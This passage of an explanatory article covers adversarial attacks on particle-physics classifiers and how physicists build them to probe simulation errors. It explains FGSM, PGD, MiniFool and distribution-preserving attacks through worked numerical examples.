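# Adversarial attacks on particle physics classifiers, and whether retraining on attacked data restores accuracy

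## Collider event classifiers and why physicists attack their own

In particle physics, a classifier is a program that sorts recorded collisions, or parts of them, into categories. Usually the categories are signal, the process a physicist wants to study, and background, everything else that resembles it. Neural networks now do much of this sorting at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN near Geneva. Because the true category of a real collision is unknown, physicists train the networks on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. An adversarial attack makes small, calculated changes to a network's inputs that alter its output. The simulation is good but never exact, so physicists attack their own networks to find out how far the sorting depends on simulated details that nobody has checked against data.

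### Events, jets and tracks

A collision event is the detector's record of the particles produced when two protons collide. ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose LHC experiments, each surround a collision point with layers of instruments. The inner layers record the paths of charged particles, called tracks, and layers farther out measure energy. Quarks and gluons, the constituents of the proton, never reach the instruments individually. An energetic quark or gluon turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. A classifier may work on a whole event or on one jet at a time.

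A few quantities describe each object. Transverse momentum (pT), measured in GeV (giga-electronvolts), is the part of the momentum perpendicular to the beam. The angle φ around the beam and the pseudorapidity η = −ln tan(θ/2) give the direction, where θ is the angle from the beam and η = 0 is perpendicular to it. A track also has impact parameters, which measure how far it misses the collision point when traced back: d0 is the distance perpendicular to the beam and z0 is the distance along it. These distances matter most in flavour tagging, the task of deciding which kind of quark a jet came from. As the ATLAS Collaboration explains in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025), particles containing a bottom quark live about 1.5 picoseconds, long enough to travel from a few millimetres to centimetres before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products often miss the collision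 point.

To a network, an event or a jet is a row of such numbers. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, built three classifiers that show the range:

- One separates events with a pair of top quarks from events with a pair of W bosons. It has 12 inputs, mainly the momenta and angles of the two hardest jets and of an electron or muon, plus a count of jets.
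- One separates quark jets from gluon jets, using up to 50 tracks with six numbers each.
- One decides whether an event's missing transverse energy, the sideways imbalance that escaping particles leave behind, exceeds 60 GeV.

For comparison, they also wrote a cut-based selection for each task, which applies a few fixed thresholds to physical quantities. The top-quark selection requires more than two jets, with the hardest above 60 GeV and the next hardest above 40 GeV.

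Training starts from labels in the simulation's record. ATLAS, for example, labels a simulated jet as a b-jet if it contains a bottom hadron with a pT above 5 GeV. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the network processes real data.

The three networks have roughly 7,000, 100,000 and 400,000 parameters, far fewer than those in use at the LHC. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, describes a current ATLAS flavour tagger with 12 million parameters, trained on 417 million jets. ATLAS has since trained one with 86 million parameters on 7.7 billion jets, which at strict thresholds reduced the number of wrongly accepted charm jets by a factor of up to 1.8. Newer taggers also use more kinds of raw measurement,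 so the simulation has to reproduce more kinds of data accurately.

### Scoring a classifier

A network gives each event a score, and physicists accept the events above some threshold. Signal efficiency is the fraction of true signal events they accept. Flek and colleagues define background rejection as the fraction of background events rejected, while ATLAS defines it as the reciprocal of the fraction accepted.

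Suppose four signal events score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five background events score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 accepts three of the four signal events, an efficiency of 75%. It also accepts one of the five background events, so the rejection is 0.8 in the first convention and 5 in the second. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes that background event but also a signal event, which lowers the efficiency to 50%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off over all possible thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random signal event scores above a random background event, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Here the signal event scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.80.

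In the top-quark task, the cut-based selection accepted 39.4% of the signal and rejected 87.6% of the background. At the same background rejection, the network accepted 60.0% of the signal, and its AUC was 0.842. Much of the gain comes from relations among the inputs that a few separate thresholds cannot use. The simulation must therefore also reproduce these relations, which are the hardest thing to check.

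### How physicists check the simulation

Errors can enter the simulation at every stage. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) lists the calculation of the initial scattering, the shower of quarks and gluons, their conversion into observable particles, and the detector, whose sensors may be slightly out of position or calibration. The detector also ages. CMS trained some of the taggers in its trigger, the system that decides in real time which collisions to keep, on simulated detector conditions that were ideal for the start of the run in 2022. The real detector no longer matches those conditions because of radiation damage and hardware failures, so *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) checks the taggers against collisions from 2024.

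Physicists routinely check simulation against data by plotting a histogram of each input in both and comparing the shapes. For flavour-tagging inputs, Stein and colleagues report that the two typically agree to within 10–20%. Physicists may also compare the Pearson correlation of each pair of inputs, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two follow a straight line. They make these comparisons in control regions, which are parts of the data with little signal. They don't look at the data in the region where a signal might appear until the analysis is final, so that they can't tune the method to get a particular result.

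A stronger check for jet taggers uses the classifier itself. Physicists isolate a fairly pure sample of, say, b-jets in real data without using the tagger, then measure what fraction the tagger accepts. They divide this fraction, the tagger's efficiency, by its efficiency in simulation to get a correction called a scale factor. Virtually every ATLAS and CMS analysis that relies on jet tagging applies scale factors, according to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026). These factors are often a leading source of systematic uncertainty, the possible error in a result from imperfect simulation, calibration or method rather than from limited data.

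The ATLAS Collaboration gives recent values in *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026). In the strictest score interval, the b-jet factors lie between 0.92 and 0.98, with uncertainties from 8.5% at low momentum down to 1.7%. The factors for charm jets mistaken for b-jets run from 1.07 to 1.74, with uncertainties of 12% to 32%. No single charm-jet factor is far from 1 given its uncertainty, but all four are above 1, so the tagger probably makes this mistake more often in real data than in simulation. Analysts weight each simulated event by the product of the factors for its jets, so an event with two b-jets at 0.976 each counts as 0.953 of an event.

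### What the checks leave untested

A simulation can be wrong even when its histograms and pairwise correlations match nature perfectly. For example, suppose three inputs each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they are independent in the simulation, but in nature the third is always the product of the first two. Every histogram matches, and every pairwise correlation is zero in both samples. But the product of all three inputs is always +1 in nature and only half the time in the simulation, so a classifier that computed it would tell the samples apart with an AUC of 0.75.

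Checking combinations one by one soon becomes impractical. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs and 220 triples. The flavour tagger of Stein and colleagues has 184 inputs, which form 16,836 pairs and more than a million triples. A joint histogram of 12 inputs with ten bins each would have a trillion cells, far too many for the 100,000 events in the top-quark study to fill. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) point out that in practice the comparisons rarely go beyond single inputs, pairwise correlations and perhaps a few two-dimensional plots. They add that the signal region may have errors that the control regions do not share.

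Scale factors do better, because they reflect any error that changes the tagger's acceptance rate, however many inputs it involves. But each one is an average over the jets in a calibration sample, and ATLAS has to assume that it holds for other physical processes. The measurement also depends on simulation. When ATLAS replaced Pythia, its standard program for simulating the shower and the formation of particles, with another program, Herwig, some b-jet factors changed by as much as 26%, the largest uncertainty in the analysis. The method also needs a pure sample of signal in real data, which a search for an undiscovered particle doesn't have.

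Physicists also test classifiers by swapping simulation programs, and the results are partly reassuring. When Herwig replaced Pythia, the efficiency of ATLAS's GN2 tagger at its 70% setting changed by less than 2% for b-jets and by about 10% for charm jets. Overall, GN2 depended on the choice of program about as much as its simpler predecessor did. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, thought such comparisons were unlikely to cover all the ways in which both programs could be wrong, because the difference between two programs is only one direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

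### Attacks as stand-ins for unknown errors

To address this, they borrowed the adversarial attack from AI safety research, introducing it to the field. They imagined a demon that slightly alters each jet between the collision and its measurement, confusing the network as much as possible while the usual checks still pass. The attack represents unnoticed errors in the simulation. Nobody expects anyone to tamper with collision data, and Bechtle and colleagues rate security concerns in the field as "of very little to no importance". In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) worry that small errors in modelling the instruments teach a network features that do not exist in nature, and that the resulting loss of performance on real data may never be noticed.

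Random noise is a weaker test than an attack because random shifts mostly cancel, while calculated ones add up. If a network responds roughly linearly to small changes, and 184 inputs matter equally, shifting each by one small unit in the harmful direction moves the output by 184 units. With random signs, the output typically moves by about 14. There is no reason to expect real simulation errors to line up against one particular network, so an attack is close to a worst case. A network that withstands it is probably safe from errors of that size and type, but one that fails may still do well on real data.

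How pessimistic the test is depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target network's gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when each input changes slightly. For a grey-box attack, physicists use a separately trained network of the same design to compute changes to the inputs, then test the target on the changed inputs. Bechtle and colleagues prefer grey-box attacks for testing defences, because a flaw in the simulation exists before the network is trained and so cannot have been fitted to it. They also say that they began with white-box attacks and found it very hard to build networks that withstood them, so a defence that holds against a grey-box attack has passed the easier test.

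In either case, the attack starts from a nominal event, one exactly as the simulation produced it, and makes an attacked copy with altered inputs and the same true label. The simplest measure of success is the fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted class changes. Bechtle and colleagues, and Flek and colleagues in the study with the three classifiers, count every changed decision. However, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, consider only events that the network classified correctly before the attack, and count how many it then gets wrong.

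Seven of the nine events scored earlier are on the correct side of a threshold of 0.55. Suppose an attack pushes the signal event at 0.6 and the background event at 0.7 below the threshold. Two of the nine decisions have changed, so the fooling ratio is 22%. Only one of the seven correct decisions (14%) has become wrong, and the number of correct decisions is still seven because the background event has moved to the correct side. The fooling ratio therefore measures how easily decisions flip, while the efficiency or the AUC is needed to measure how much worse the sorting has become.

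The usual remedy is adversarial training, a term with two meanings in physics. In one, physicists train the classifier on attacked events with their correct labels, so that it learns to give the right answer despite the changes. CMS trains its newest flavour tagger, UParT, this way, by injecting distortions into the inputs (*Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*, 2026). CMS has already commissioned UParT on data from the current run (*Physics Objects in CMS Run 3*, 2026).

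The other meaning involves training a second network alongside the first with an opposing goal. For instance, the second network may try to infer from the classifier's internal values whether an event is real or simulated, while the classifier's training penalises any information that makes this possible. ATLAS's GELATO trigger, which picks out unusual collisions, was also developed by training two networks against each other, though its purpose is unrelated to errors in simulation. Only training on attacked events tests whether retraining can restore the accuracy lost to an attack.

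## Building an attack that stays within measurement uncertainties

An attacked event can represent an unnoticed simulation error only if each change is small enough for physicists to have missed it. Building an attack therefore starts with setting a limit on how much each input can change. An algorithm then searches for the most harmful change within those limits.

### How far each input may move

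To limit the attack on their flavour tagger, Stein and colleagues rescaled the 184 inputs so that each had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training jets, then shifted every input by the same amount, ε. At their largest setting, ε = 0.05, an input shifts by 5% of its standard deviation. They also capped each change at 25% of the original value. They did not change whole-number inputs, such as the number of tracks, or the default values that fill in for missing measurements, because a small shift in either has no physical meaning.

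A single ε is convenient when the individual uncertainties of 184 inputs are unknown. But the spread of a quantity across jets is largely unrelated to how precisely a detector measures it. If jet momenta had a spread of 50 GeV, ε = 0.05 would shift every jet's momentum by 2.5 GeV, which is 8% for a 30 GeV jet and 0.8% for a 300 GeV jet.

The 2026 study of the three classifiers gives each input its own measurement uncertainty instead, proportional to the input's size:

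σᵢ = fᵢ |xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the nominal value of input i and fᵢ is a fixed fraction. The attack may move an input by at most 3σᵢ. It is convenient to count shifts in units of σᵢ, as zᵢ = (attacked value − nominal value)/σᵢ, so that the cap is |zᵢ| ≤ 3. The fractions differ by input and by task:

| Task | Input | Fraction fᵢ | Example value | σᵢ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks; quark and gluon jets | Transverse momentum | 2% | 100 GeV | 2 GeV | 6 GeV |
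| | Angles | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| | Impact parameters d0, z0 | 0.5% | 0.2 mm | 1 μm | 3 μm |
| | Electric charge | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing transverse energy | Momentum components p_x, p_z | 4% | 50 GeV | 2 GeV | 6 GeV |
| | Momentum component p_y | 0.1% | 50 GeV | 0.05 GeV | 0.15 GeV |
| | Impact parameter d0 | 0.2% | 0.2 mm | 0.4 μm | 1.2 μm |

The physicists who chose these fractions describe the track-level fractions as realistic detector resolutions. They also recommend fixing the limits in advance so that nobody can adjust them to make the attack look more damaging.

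Capping the change to each input still permits very implausible events. If measurement errors were independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), a given input would be off by more than 3σ in 0.27% of events. The top-quark classifier's 12 inputs would all be that far off in about one in 10³¹ events. The attack therefore needs something besides the cap to discourage such combinations.

### From one step to many

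The simplest way to use up the allowance is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. The attacker computes the gradient of the trained network's loss with respect to each input, keeps only its sign, and moves the inputs so that the loss goes up:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Only the sign of each input's gradient matters because, for small shifts, the loss rises by the sum of each input's gradient times its shift. Each term is largest when its input shifts as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient, regardless of how the other inputs shift. If input i can shift by at most aᵢ, the shift that raises the loss most is therefore aᵢ times the sign of that input's gradient.

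Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, no other change within the limits does more harm than this single step. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction partway through the step, and Stein and colleagues note that the attack may then do no harm.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

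xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the event to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. With a separate limit for each input, projection is just clipping. If a jet may have between 94 and 106 GeV and a step takes it to 106.4 GeV, the projection puts it back at 106 GeV.

The loss of a deep network has many peaks, and PGD may stop at one that is not the highest. A PGD run therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage that the limits permit. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small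 photographs, where every pixel has the same limit, so it may not carry over fully to collider inputs with very unequal limits.

### One event by hand

A logistic classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack on paper. Suppose it separates signal from background using the transverse momenta of two jets, x₁ and x₂, and the pseudorapidity of a muon, x₃. It first computes

h = 0.02x₁ + 0.04x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 3.4

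and then the score p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), the estimated probability of signal. Take a true signal event with jets of 100 and 50 GeV and a muon at 1.0. Then h = 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 3.4 = 0.1 and p = 0.525, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier gets the event right, though only just.

The cross-entropy loss of a signal event is −ln p, which is 0.644 here. Its gradient with respect to each input is (p − 1) times that input's weight: −0.0095 per GeV for the first jet's momentum, −0.0190 per GeV for the second jet's momentum, and +0.2375 per unit of the muon's pseudorapidity. To raise the loss, the attack must lower both momenta and increase the pseudorapidity.

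With the fractions in the table, σ is 2 GeV, 1 GeV and 0.001 for the three inputs. A full step of 3σ changes them to 94 GeV, 47 GeV and 1.003. The changes to the two jets lower h by 0.12 each, and the change to the muon lowers it by 0.0015. This brings h down to −0.1415 and the score to 0.465, so the classifier now classifies the event as background.

The muon's gradient is by far the largest of the three, yet it contributes less than 1% of the fall because its limit is so tight. The attack therefore depends on the limits as much as on the network. Doubling the fraction for momenta would nearly double the fall for this event, while doubling the fraction for angles would hardly change it.

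The three-classifier study used 20 steps of size 0.04 for the top-quark and quark–gluon tasks, and 15 steps of size 0.02 for missing energy. If the step is in units of σ, 20 steps of 0.04 move each input by at most 0.8σ. The example event would then have jets of 98.4 and 49.2 GeV and a score of 0.509, so it would still be classified correctly. It would take 32 steps to change the decision and 75 to reach the cap.

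The same settings could have quite different effects in other units. If the step were a fraction of the spread across the sample, and jet momenta had a spread of 50 GeV, each step would be 2 GeV, and the first jet would reach its cap after three steps. The strength of an attack therefore doesn't depend only on the size of the cap.

### Penalties for implausible changes

Left to itself, PGD would push most inputs to their caps, and the shifts might show up in the histograms that physicists check. The three-classifier study therefore adds two penalties to the loss. Written as a quantity for the attack to increase, its objective is

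cross-entropy − 0.5 · χ² − 0.5 · mean(z²)

The cross-entropy term grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse, as in the example. For a background event the term is −ln(1 − p), so the attack increases it by raising the score instead of lowering it.

The χ² (chi-squared) term compares the histograms of the inputs before and after the attack. In its usual form, it divides the change in each bin's event count by the statistical uncertainty, squares the result and sums over the bins. A bin with 400 events has an uncertainty of about 20, so an attack that raised the count to 410 would add 0.25 to χ², and one that raised it to 440 would add 4. The term has to be calculated over many events together, because the effect of one event's shift on the histograms depends on how the others shift. For the same percentage changes, a sample 100 times as large would give a χ² 100 times as large.

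The last term is a prior, an assumption about which shifts are likely. If measurement errors are Gaussian, the log-probability of a shift falls in proportion to z². Subtracting the mean of z² therefore biases the attack toward shifts that ordinary measurement errors could have produced.

In the example, the full step gave every input |z| = 3, so the mean of z² was 9. Leaving the muon unchanged would have reduced that mean to 6 while shrinking the fall in h by less than 1%. The penalty therefore favors attacks that mainly change the inputs that cause the most damage per σ and leave the others nearly untouched.

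The attack also uses a Gaussian weight to shrink the step of any input that has already moved far from its nominal value. With a weight of exp(−z²/2), for instance, the step at 2σ would be 14% as long as the step at the nominal value. The projection then clips any shift beyond 3σ.

Only the projection is an absolute restriction. The penalties discourage certain changes, but the attack will still make them if they harm the classifier enough. The weight of 0.5 for each penalty is therefore a choice about how conspicuous the attack may be, not a value determined by the detector. The attack by Bechtle and colleagues instead constrains the dataset as a whole and sets no measurement limit on individual events.

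### A margin instead of the cross-entropy

The same study tried a second form of the attack, which replaces the cross-entropy with a term adapted from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen class t. They minimised the size of the change plus a constant c times

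f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

where the Z values are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. As long as some other class is ahead of t, f is positive. It reaches zero when t draws level and stops falling when t leads by κ, so κ sets how confident the wrong decision must be. A binary search finds a suitable value of c.

They had compared seven formulas for this term. Cross-entropy did worst, and the quality of its attacks differed from the best formula's by a factor of three. This is because a very confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. For one of their formulas, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the successful attack, about half a million times larger. No single value of c can balance damage against size over such a range. The network's outputs before conversion to probabilities change much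 more evenly.

A physicist testing a collider classifier usually has no target class and only wants the network to abandon the true one, y. This reverses the order of the subtraction. The margin becomes

m = Z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ

which is positive while the network is right and negative once it is wrong. For a classifier with a single output h, as in the example, m equals h for signal and −h for background.

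An attack must therefore add max(m, −κ) to an objective it minimises, or subtract it from one it maximises. The signs are easy to get wrong. For example, minimising the original formula with the true class in place of t would make the network more confident in the right answer.

With the margin term, κ controls how far an event moves. Without the penalties, each input of the example event must move by 1.24σ to reach h = 0, where an attack with κ = 0 stops. With κ = 0.1, the attack continues to h = −0.1, which requires a shift of 2.48σ per input. With κ = 0.2, the required shift would be 3.73σ, which exceeds the cap. In the three-classifier study, changing κ adjusted the fooling ratio, but higher values distorted individual inputs more and could push them outside the physical constraints.

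The two forms also weight events differently. With cross-entropy, the push on h for a signal event is 1 − p. This is 0.475 for the example event, 0.02 for a signal event with a score of 0.98, and 0.9 for one with a score of 0.1, which the classifier already gets wrong. The margin term pushes every correctly classified event equally hard and stops once an event is wrong by κ.

Plain PGD uses only the sign of the loss gradient, so the gradient's size has no effect. The size matters once the objective includes penalties, and an event the classifier labels confidently may then stay unchanged under cross-entropy but move under the margin term. The two loss terms gave similar results on the top-quark task, and the study used only cross-entropy for the other two tasks.

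### MiniFool: a cost for each event

MiniFool, which Flek and colleagues published in November 2025, has no cap at all. They developed it for IceCube, a detector of more than 5,000 light sensors in the ice at the South Pole, to test a network that looks for tau neutrinos. For each event, MiniFool searches for the attacked inputs that minimise

cost = A · D + B · (f − g)²

where D is the mean over all N inputs of the squared shift in units of σ, the same quantity as mean(z²) above for a single event. The second term contains f, the probability that the network assigns to the class it originally chose, and a target g, usually 0. A and B are weights. The search leaves the probabilities of the other classes free, although a user can set targets for those too.

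If a small change is enough to overturn the decision, it sharply reduces the second term while adding little penalty, and the minimum lies at a different class. If only a large change would overturn it, the minimum lies close to the original event. The attack can therefore fail, and a failure is evidence that the decision is robust.

MiniFool starts from the network's own decision and doesn't need the true label, so physicists can apply it to real collisions or neutrinos. It therefore also pushes a misclassified event away from the wrong class and may correct it, whereas an attack that raises the cross-entropy pushes the event further in the wrong direction.

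#### Correlated uncertainties

Both MiniFool's D and the prior in the three-classifier study treat the error on each input as independent of the others. Flek and colleagues give a simple extension for MiniFool. They replace the sum of squared shifts with

dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

where d is the list of shifts and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each input's error and how strongly the errors of each pair go together.

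Suppose the errors on two jet momenta have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both depend on the same calibration. If both jets shift up by 1σ, the expression equals 1.1. If one shifts up and the other down, it equals 10. With independent errors, it would equal 2 in both cases. The extension therefore penalizes the attack less for imitating a calibration error than for making changes that such an error could not cause. However, physicists need to know the covariances to use it, and the published MiniFool tests on IceCube and CMS data use independent uncertainties.

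#### The scale parameter

To measure how robust a classification is, Flek and colleagues multiply all the nominal uncertainties σ⁰ by a common factor s, so that σ = s · σ⁰. They repeat the attack for different values of s and record where the classification changes. They consider a classification fragile if it changes at s ≤ 1, and robust if it changes only at s much greater than 1.

The value of s differs from the number of standard deviations that the inputs move, as the example event shows. With A = B = 1 and s = 1, the minimum of the cost shifts each jet by only 0.016σ and leaves the score at 0.525. The decision changes at s = 9.1, where the jets have moved by only 1.25 times their nominal uncertainties.

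Overturning the decision by lowering the score from 0.525 to 0.5 reduces the second term by only 0.026, while moving the two jets by 1.25σ each adds 1.04 to the first term at s = 1. That increase scales as 1/s², so it shrinks as s grows.

The number of inputs also affects s, because D is an average. If the classifier had 597 further inputs that it ignored, the same two shifts would add only 0.005 to the cost at s = 1, and the decision would change at s = 0.65 instead of 9.1. The event would look fragile instead of robust, although the classifier and the required change were the same. Values of s are therefore best used to compare events within one network, with A and B fixed. Flek and colleagues mainly use them this way, to compare real events with simulated ones passed through the same network.

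#### Uncertainties and computing time in practice

For IceCube, the inputs are images of 60 × 500 pixels, each holding one sensor's light signal over 3.3 nanoseconds. Flek and colleagues attack only the pixels with a recorded signal and give each an uncertainty of 10% of its amplitude, which they say roughly reflects the experimental uncertainty.

They then check the attacked image against that assumption. In one simulated event, the least likely change to any pixel was 2.2σ, which is unremarkable among so many pixels. They also combined the probabilities of all the changes into a single p-value, the chance that random errors would produce changes at least as large overall. The p-value was 1, whereas Gaussian noise would typically give a D of about 1 and a p-value not close to 0 or 1. The attack therefore overturned the classifier's decision with changes that were, in total, much smaller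 than noise of the assumed size.

The uncertainty model is much cruder for DeepJet, a CMS flavour tagger with more than 600 inputs. Flek and colleagues found the uncertainties of these inputs difficult to quantify, so they set them all to one in normalised units and varied only s. They warn that the values of s have no physical interpretation and describe the test as a simple stress test. This approach has the same weakness as the single ε used by Stein and colleagues.

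MiniFool is also slow: it can take up to a few seconds to make one attacked event on a typical workstation. At one second each, a million jets would take more than 11 days. Flek and colleagues therefore stopped after ten iterations for their test sample of a million jets, but allowed up to 1,000 when they scanned s for 200 selected jets. Ten iterations may not reach the minimum, so the ten-iteration attack may understate what a full search would find.

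### Faults in the uncertainty model

Each of these attacks can only be as realistic as its σ. The rule in the three-classifier study, σᵢ = fᵢ|xᵢ|, is reasonable for momenta, where larger values tend to have larger errors. It works badly for quantities that can be zero, because it assigns no uncertainty to a value of zero even when the measurement is imperfect.

The clearest case is the angle φ around the beam. The direction of φ = 0 is a convention, so physicists could rotate the coordinates without changing the collision. Under the rule, a jet at φ = 0.03 has an uncertainty of 0.00003, while one at φ = 3 has an uncertainty of 0.003, which is a hundred times larger. The attack cannot move a jet at exactly φ = 0. Zero pseudorapidity does have a physical meaning, but detectors don't measure that direction without error either. A constant uncertainty for each angle would avoid the problem.

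The 0.5% rule has the same fault when applied to impact parameters, with more serious consequences. A track that passes straight through the collision point has d0 = 0, and the attack is not allowed to change it. At d0 = 0.1 mm, the rule gives an uncertainty of half a micrometre, whereas LHC tracking detectors achieve ten micrometres or so at best. The attack therefore barely tests the network's dependence on these inputs. The limits on angles are also so tight that the attack made no visible change in the histogram used for comparison. A network could rely on a badly simulated angle or impact parameter and still pass this test.

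The rule is a problem in the missing-energy task because it treats two equivalent directions differently. The attack may change p_x by up to 12% but p_y by only 0.3%. The tighter limit on p_y is meant to avoid artificial distortions of the transverse momentum balance. The justification given in the study is that the measured transverse momentum strongly constrains p_y, which is also correlated with p_x.

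But the same is true of p_x. The LHC's general-purpose detectors are nearly symmetric around the beam, so nothing physical distinguishes p_x from p_y. Under these limits, a 50 GeV muon travelling along the x axis can gain or lose 6 GeV, while one travelling along the y axis can gain or lose 0.15 GeV.

Restricting p_y also fails to preserve the balance, because any change in p_x alters it directly. If an event is close to the 60 GeV threshold, a 6 GeV shift in one muon's momentum can move the imbalance computed from the tracks across it. The attack then changes the quantity the network is supposed to estimate, as well as the finer details the attack is meant to test.

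Changing only one momentum component also changes the track's direction. For a muon midway between the axes, raising p_x by 12% rotates the track by 0.057 radians, about 24 times as far as the angle limit from the other two tasks would allow. Shifting the transverse momentum and the angle by their own uncertainties, then recalculating p_x and p_y, would be more consistent.

Another problem is that the prior penalises the size of the shifts but not their direction. If 1,000 jets of 100 GeV all move up by 1σ, to 102 GeV, the whole distribution shifts by 2 GeV and the mean z² is 1. If half move up by 1σ and half move down by 1σ, the mean z² is still 1, but the distribution's average does not change. Only the histogram term distinguishes between these cases, so it is the only term that specifically penalises a common shift.

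Attacks tend to create such shifts. In the logistic example, the gradient has the same sign for every event in a class, so the attack lowers the jet momenta of all signal events and raises those of all background events. If the sample contained equal numbers of both, the two shifts could largely cancel in a combined histogram, even though each class had moved by several GeV. A histogram term that compares each class separately is therefore much harder to evade than one that compares the mixture.

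## Building attacks that preserve distributions or correlations across a sample

A simulated jet has no exact counterpart in real data, so physicists cannot check whether a simulation gets a particular jet right and can only compare samples. Some attacks therefore limit how much the statistics of the whole sample can change. The first of these, from 2019, also limited the change to each jet, while two later ones do not limit how much a single event can change.

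### A second network that alters jets

Nachman and Shimmin trained two classifiers to distinguish jets from Z bosons that decay into quarks (signal) from ordinary quark and gluon jets. One classifier received up to 64 particles per jet, with three numbers per particle, and reached an AUC of 0.88. The other used only four quantities calculated from the whole jet, including its mass and transverse momentum, and reached 0.79.

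They then trained a second network, g, to play the demon. It takes any jet J and returns an altered jet g(J). If f is the classifier's score, close to 1 for signal, then for signal jets g minimises

−ln(1 − f(g(J)))

which falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1. (Nachman and Shimmin print this without the minus sign, which would drive the score up instead of down.) For background jets, g minimises

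λ · (f(J) − f(g(J)))² + Σ λᵢ · (Oᵢ(J) − Oᵢ(g(J)))²

where the Oᵢ are quantities that physicists can check in real data, here the jet's mass and transverse momentum, and each λ is a weight. The first term keeps the background scores where they were and the second keeps the mass and momentum. Signal jets have no such terms, because nobody has a pure sample of signal to compare them with.

The same g alters every jet without using its class as input, so it could represent one consistent error in the simulation. It can change each particle's transverse momentum by at most 2% and each angle by at most 0.02. Nachman and Shimmin also monitored the background as a whole with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They allowed up to 0.04 for mass and momentum and up to 0.02 for the score. They chose these thresholds by rule of thumb and write that a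 real analysis would set them from the amount of data and the known uncertainties.

They measured the damage by the expected significance of a discovery, which is roughly S/√B standard deviations for S signal and B background events. A classifier multiplies this significance by the fraction of signal it keeps divided by the square root of the fraction of background it keeps. For example, a threshold that keeps 50% of the signal and 4% of the background gives a factor of 0.5/√0.04 = 2.5, which is about the best that the classifier with 64 particles achieved.

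After the attack, the significance at the planned threshold was about 25% lower than expected. An expected five-sigma result, the usual standard for a discovery, would fall to 3.75 sigma, and making up the loss would take about 1.8 times as much data. In the control region, χ² was 14.7 for 14 degrees of freedom for the score, 25.0 for 40 for the momentum and 37.8 for 40 for the mass. These values are all consistent with chance, so they would not have alerted analysts to the attack.

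The classifier with four inputs lost only about 15%. Nachman and Shimmin attribute this to its reliance on jet mass, which g has to preserve in the background. They also stopped training the larger classifier early, when it was only as good as the smaller one, and found it nearly immune to the attack. The extra accuracy of the fully trained version therefore seems to come from the fine details that the attack can alter unnoticed, although they report some exceptions to this trend.

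This attack held the mass and momentum of each background jet nearly fixed, a stricter constraint than any check on real data. Nachman and Shimmin suggested that future attacks could constrain large batches or whole datasets instead of individual jets, so that an attacked jet would not have to resemble any original jet.

### Redrawing inputs from their own histograms

The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack, which Flek and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no limit on individual events. It works as follows:

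1. Make a finely binned histogram of each input over the whole dataset.
2. For each event, choose at random which inputs to change.
3. Replace each chosen input with a value drawn from that input's histogram, so that common values come up often and rare ones seldom.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If the predicted class has changed, keep the event; otherwise draw again, up to 100 times.

The attack needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients. It preserves each input's histogram because it draws each new value from the same distribution as the old one. It weakens the correlations because it draws each value independently of the other inputs in the event, so two inputs stay correlated only in events where neither is changed. For the network that separates top-quark jets from W-boson jets, which has 87 inputs, changing 10 inputs per event would leave each correlation at about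 78% of its original strength. Changing 44 would leave 24%, and changing all 87 would leave nothing.

Step 4 weakens the guarantee for the histograms, because the attack keeps only the draws that change the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier labels an event as signal whenever one input is high, and that input is high in 70% of events. Redrawing the input until every decision flips leaves it high in only 30%. If the input were high in half of the events, the attack would still flip every decision, but the overall histogram would look the same.

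To measure what remains of this effect, Flek and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance between the histograms before and after the attack:

D = √[½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)]

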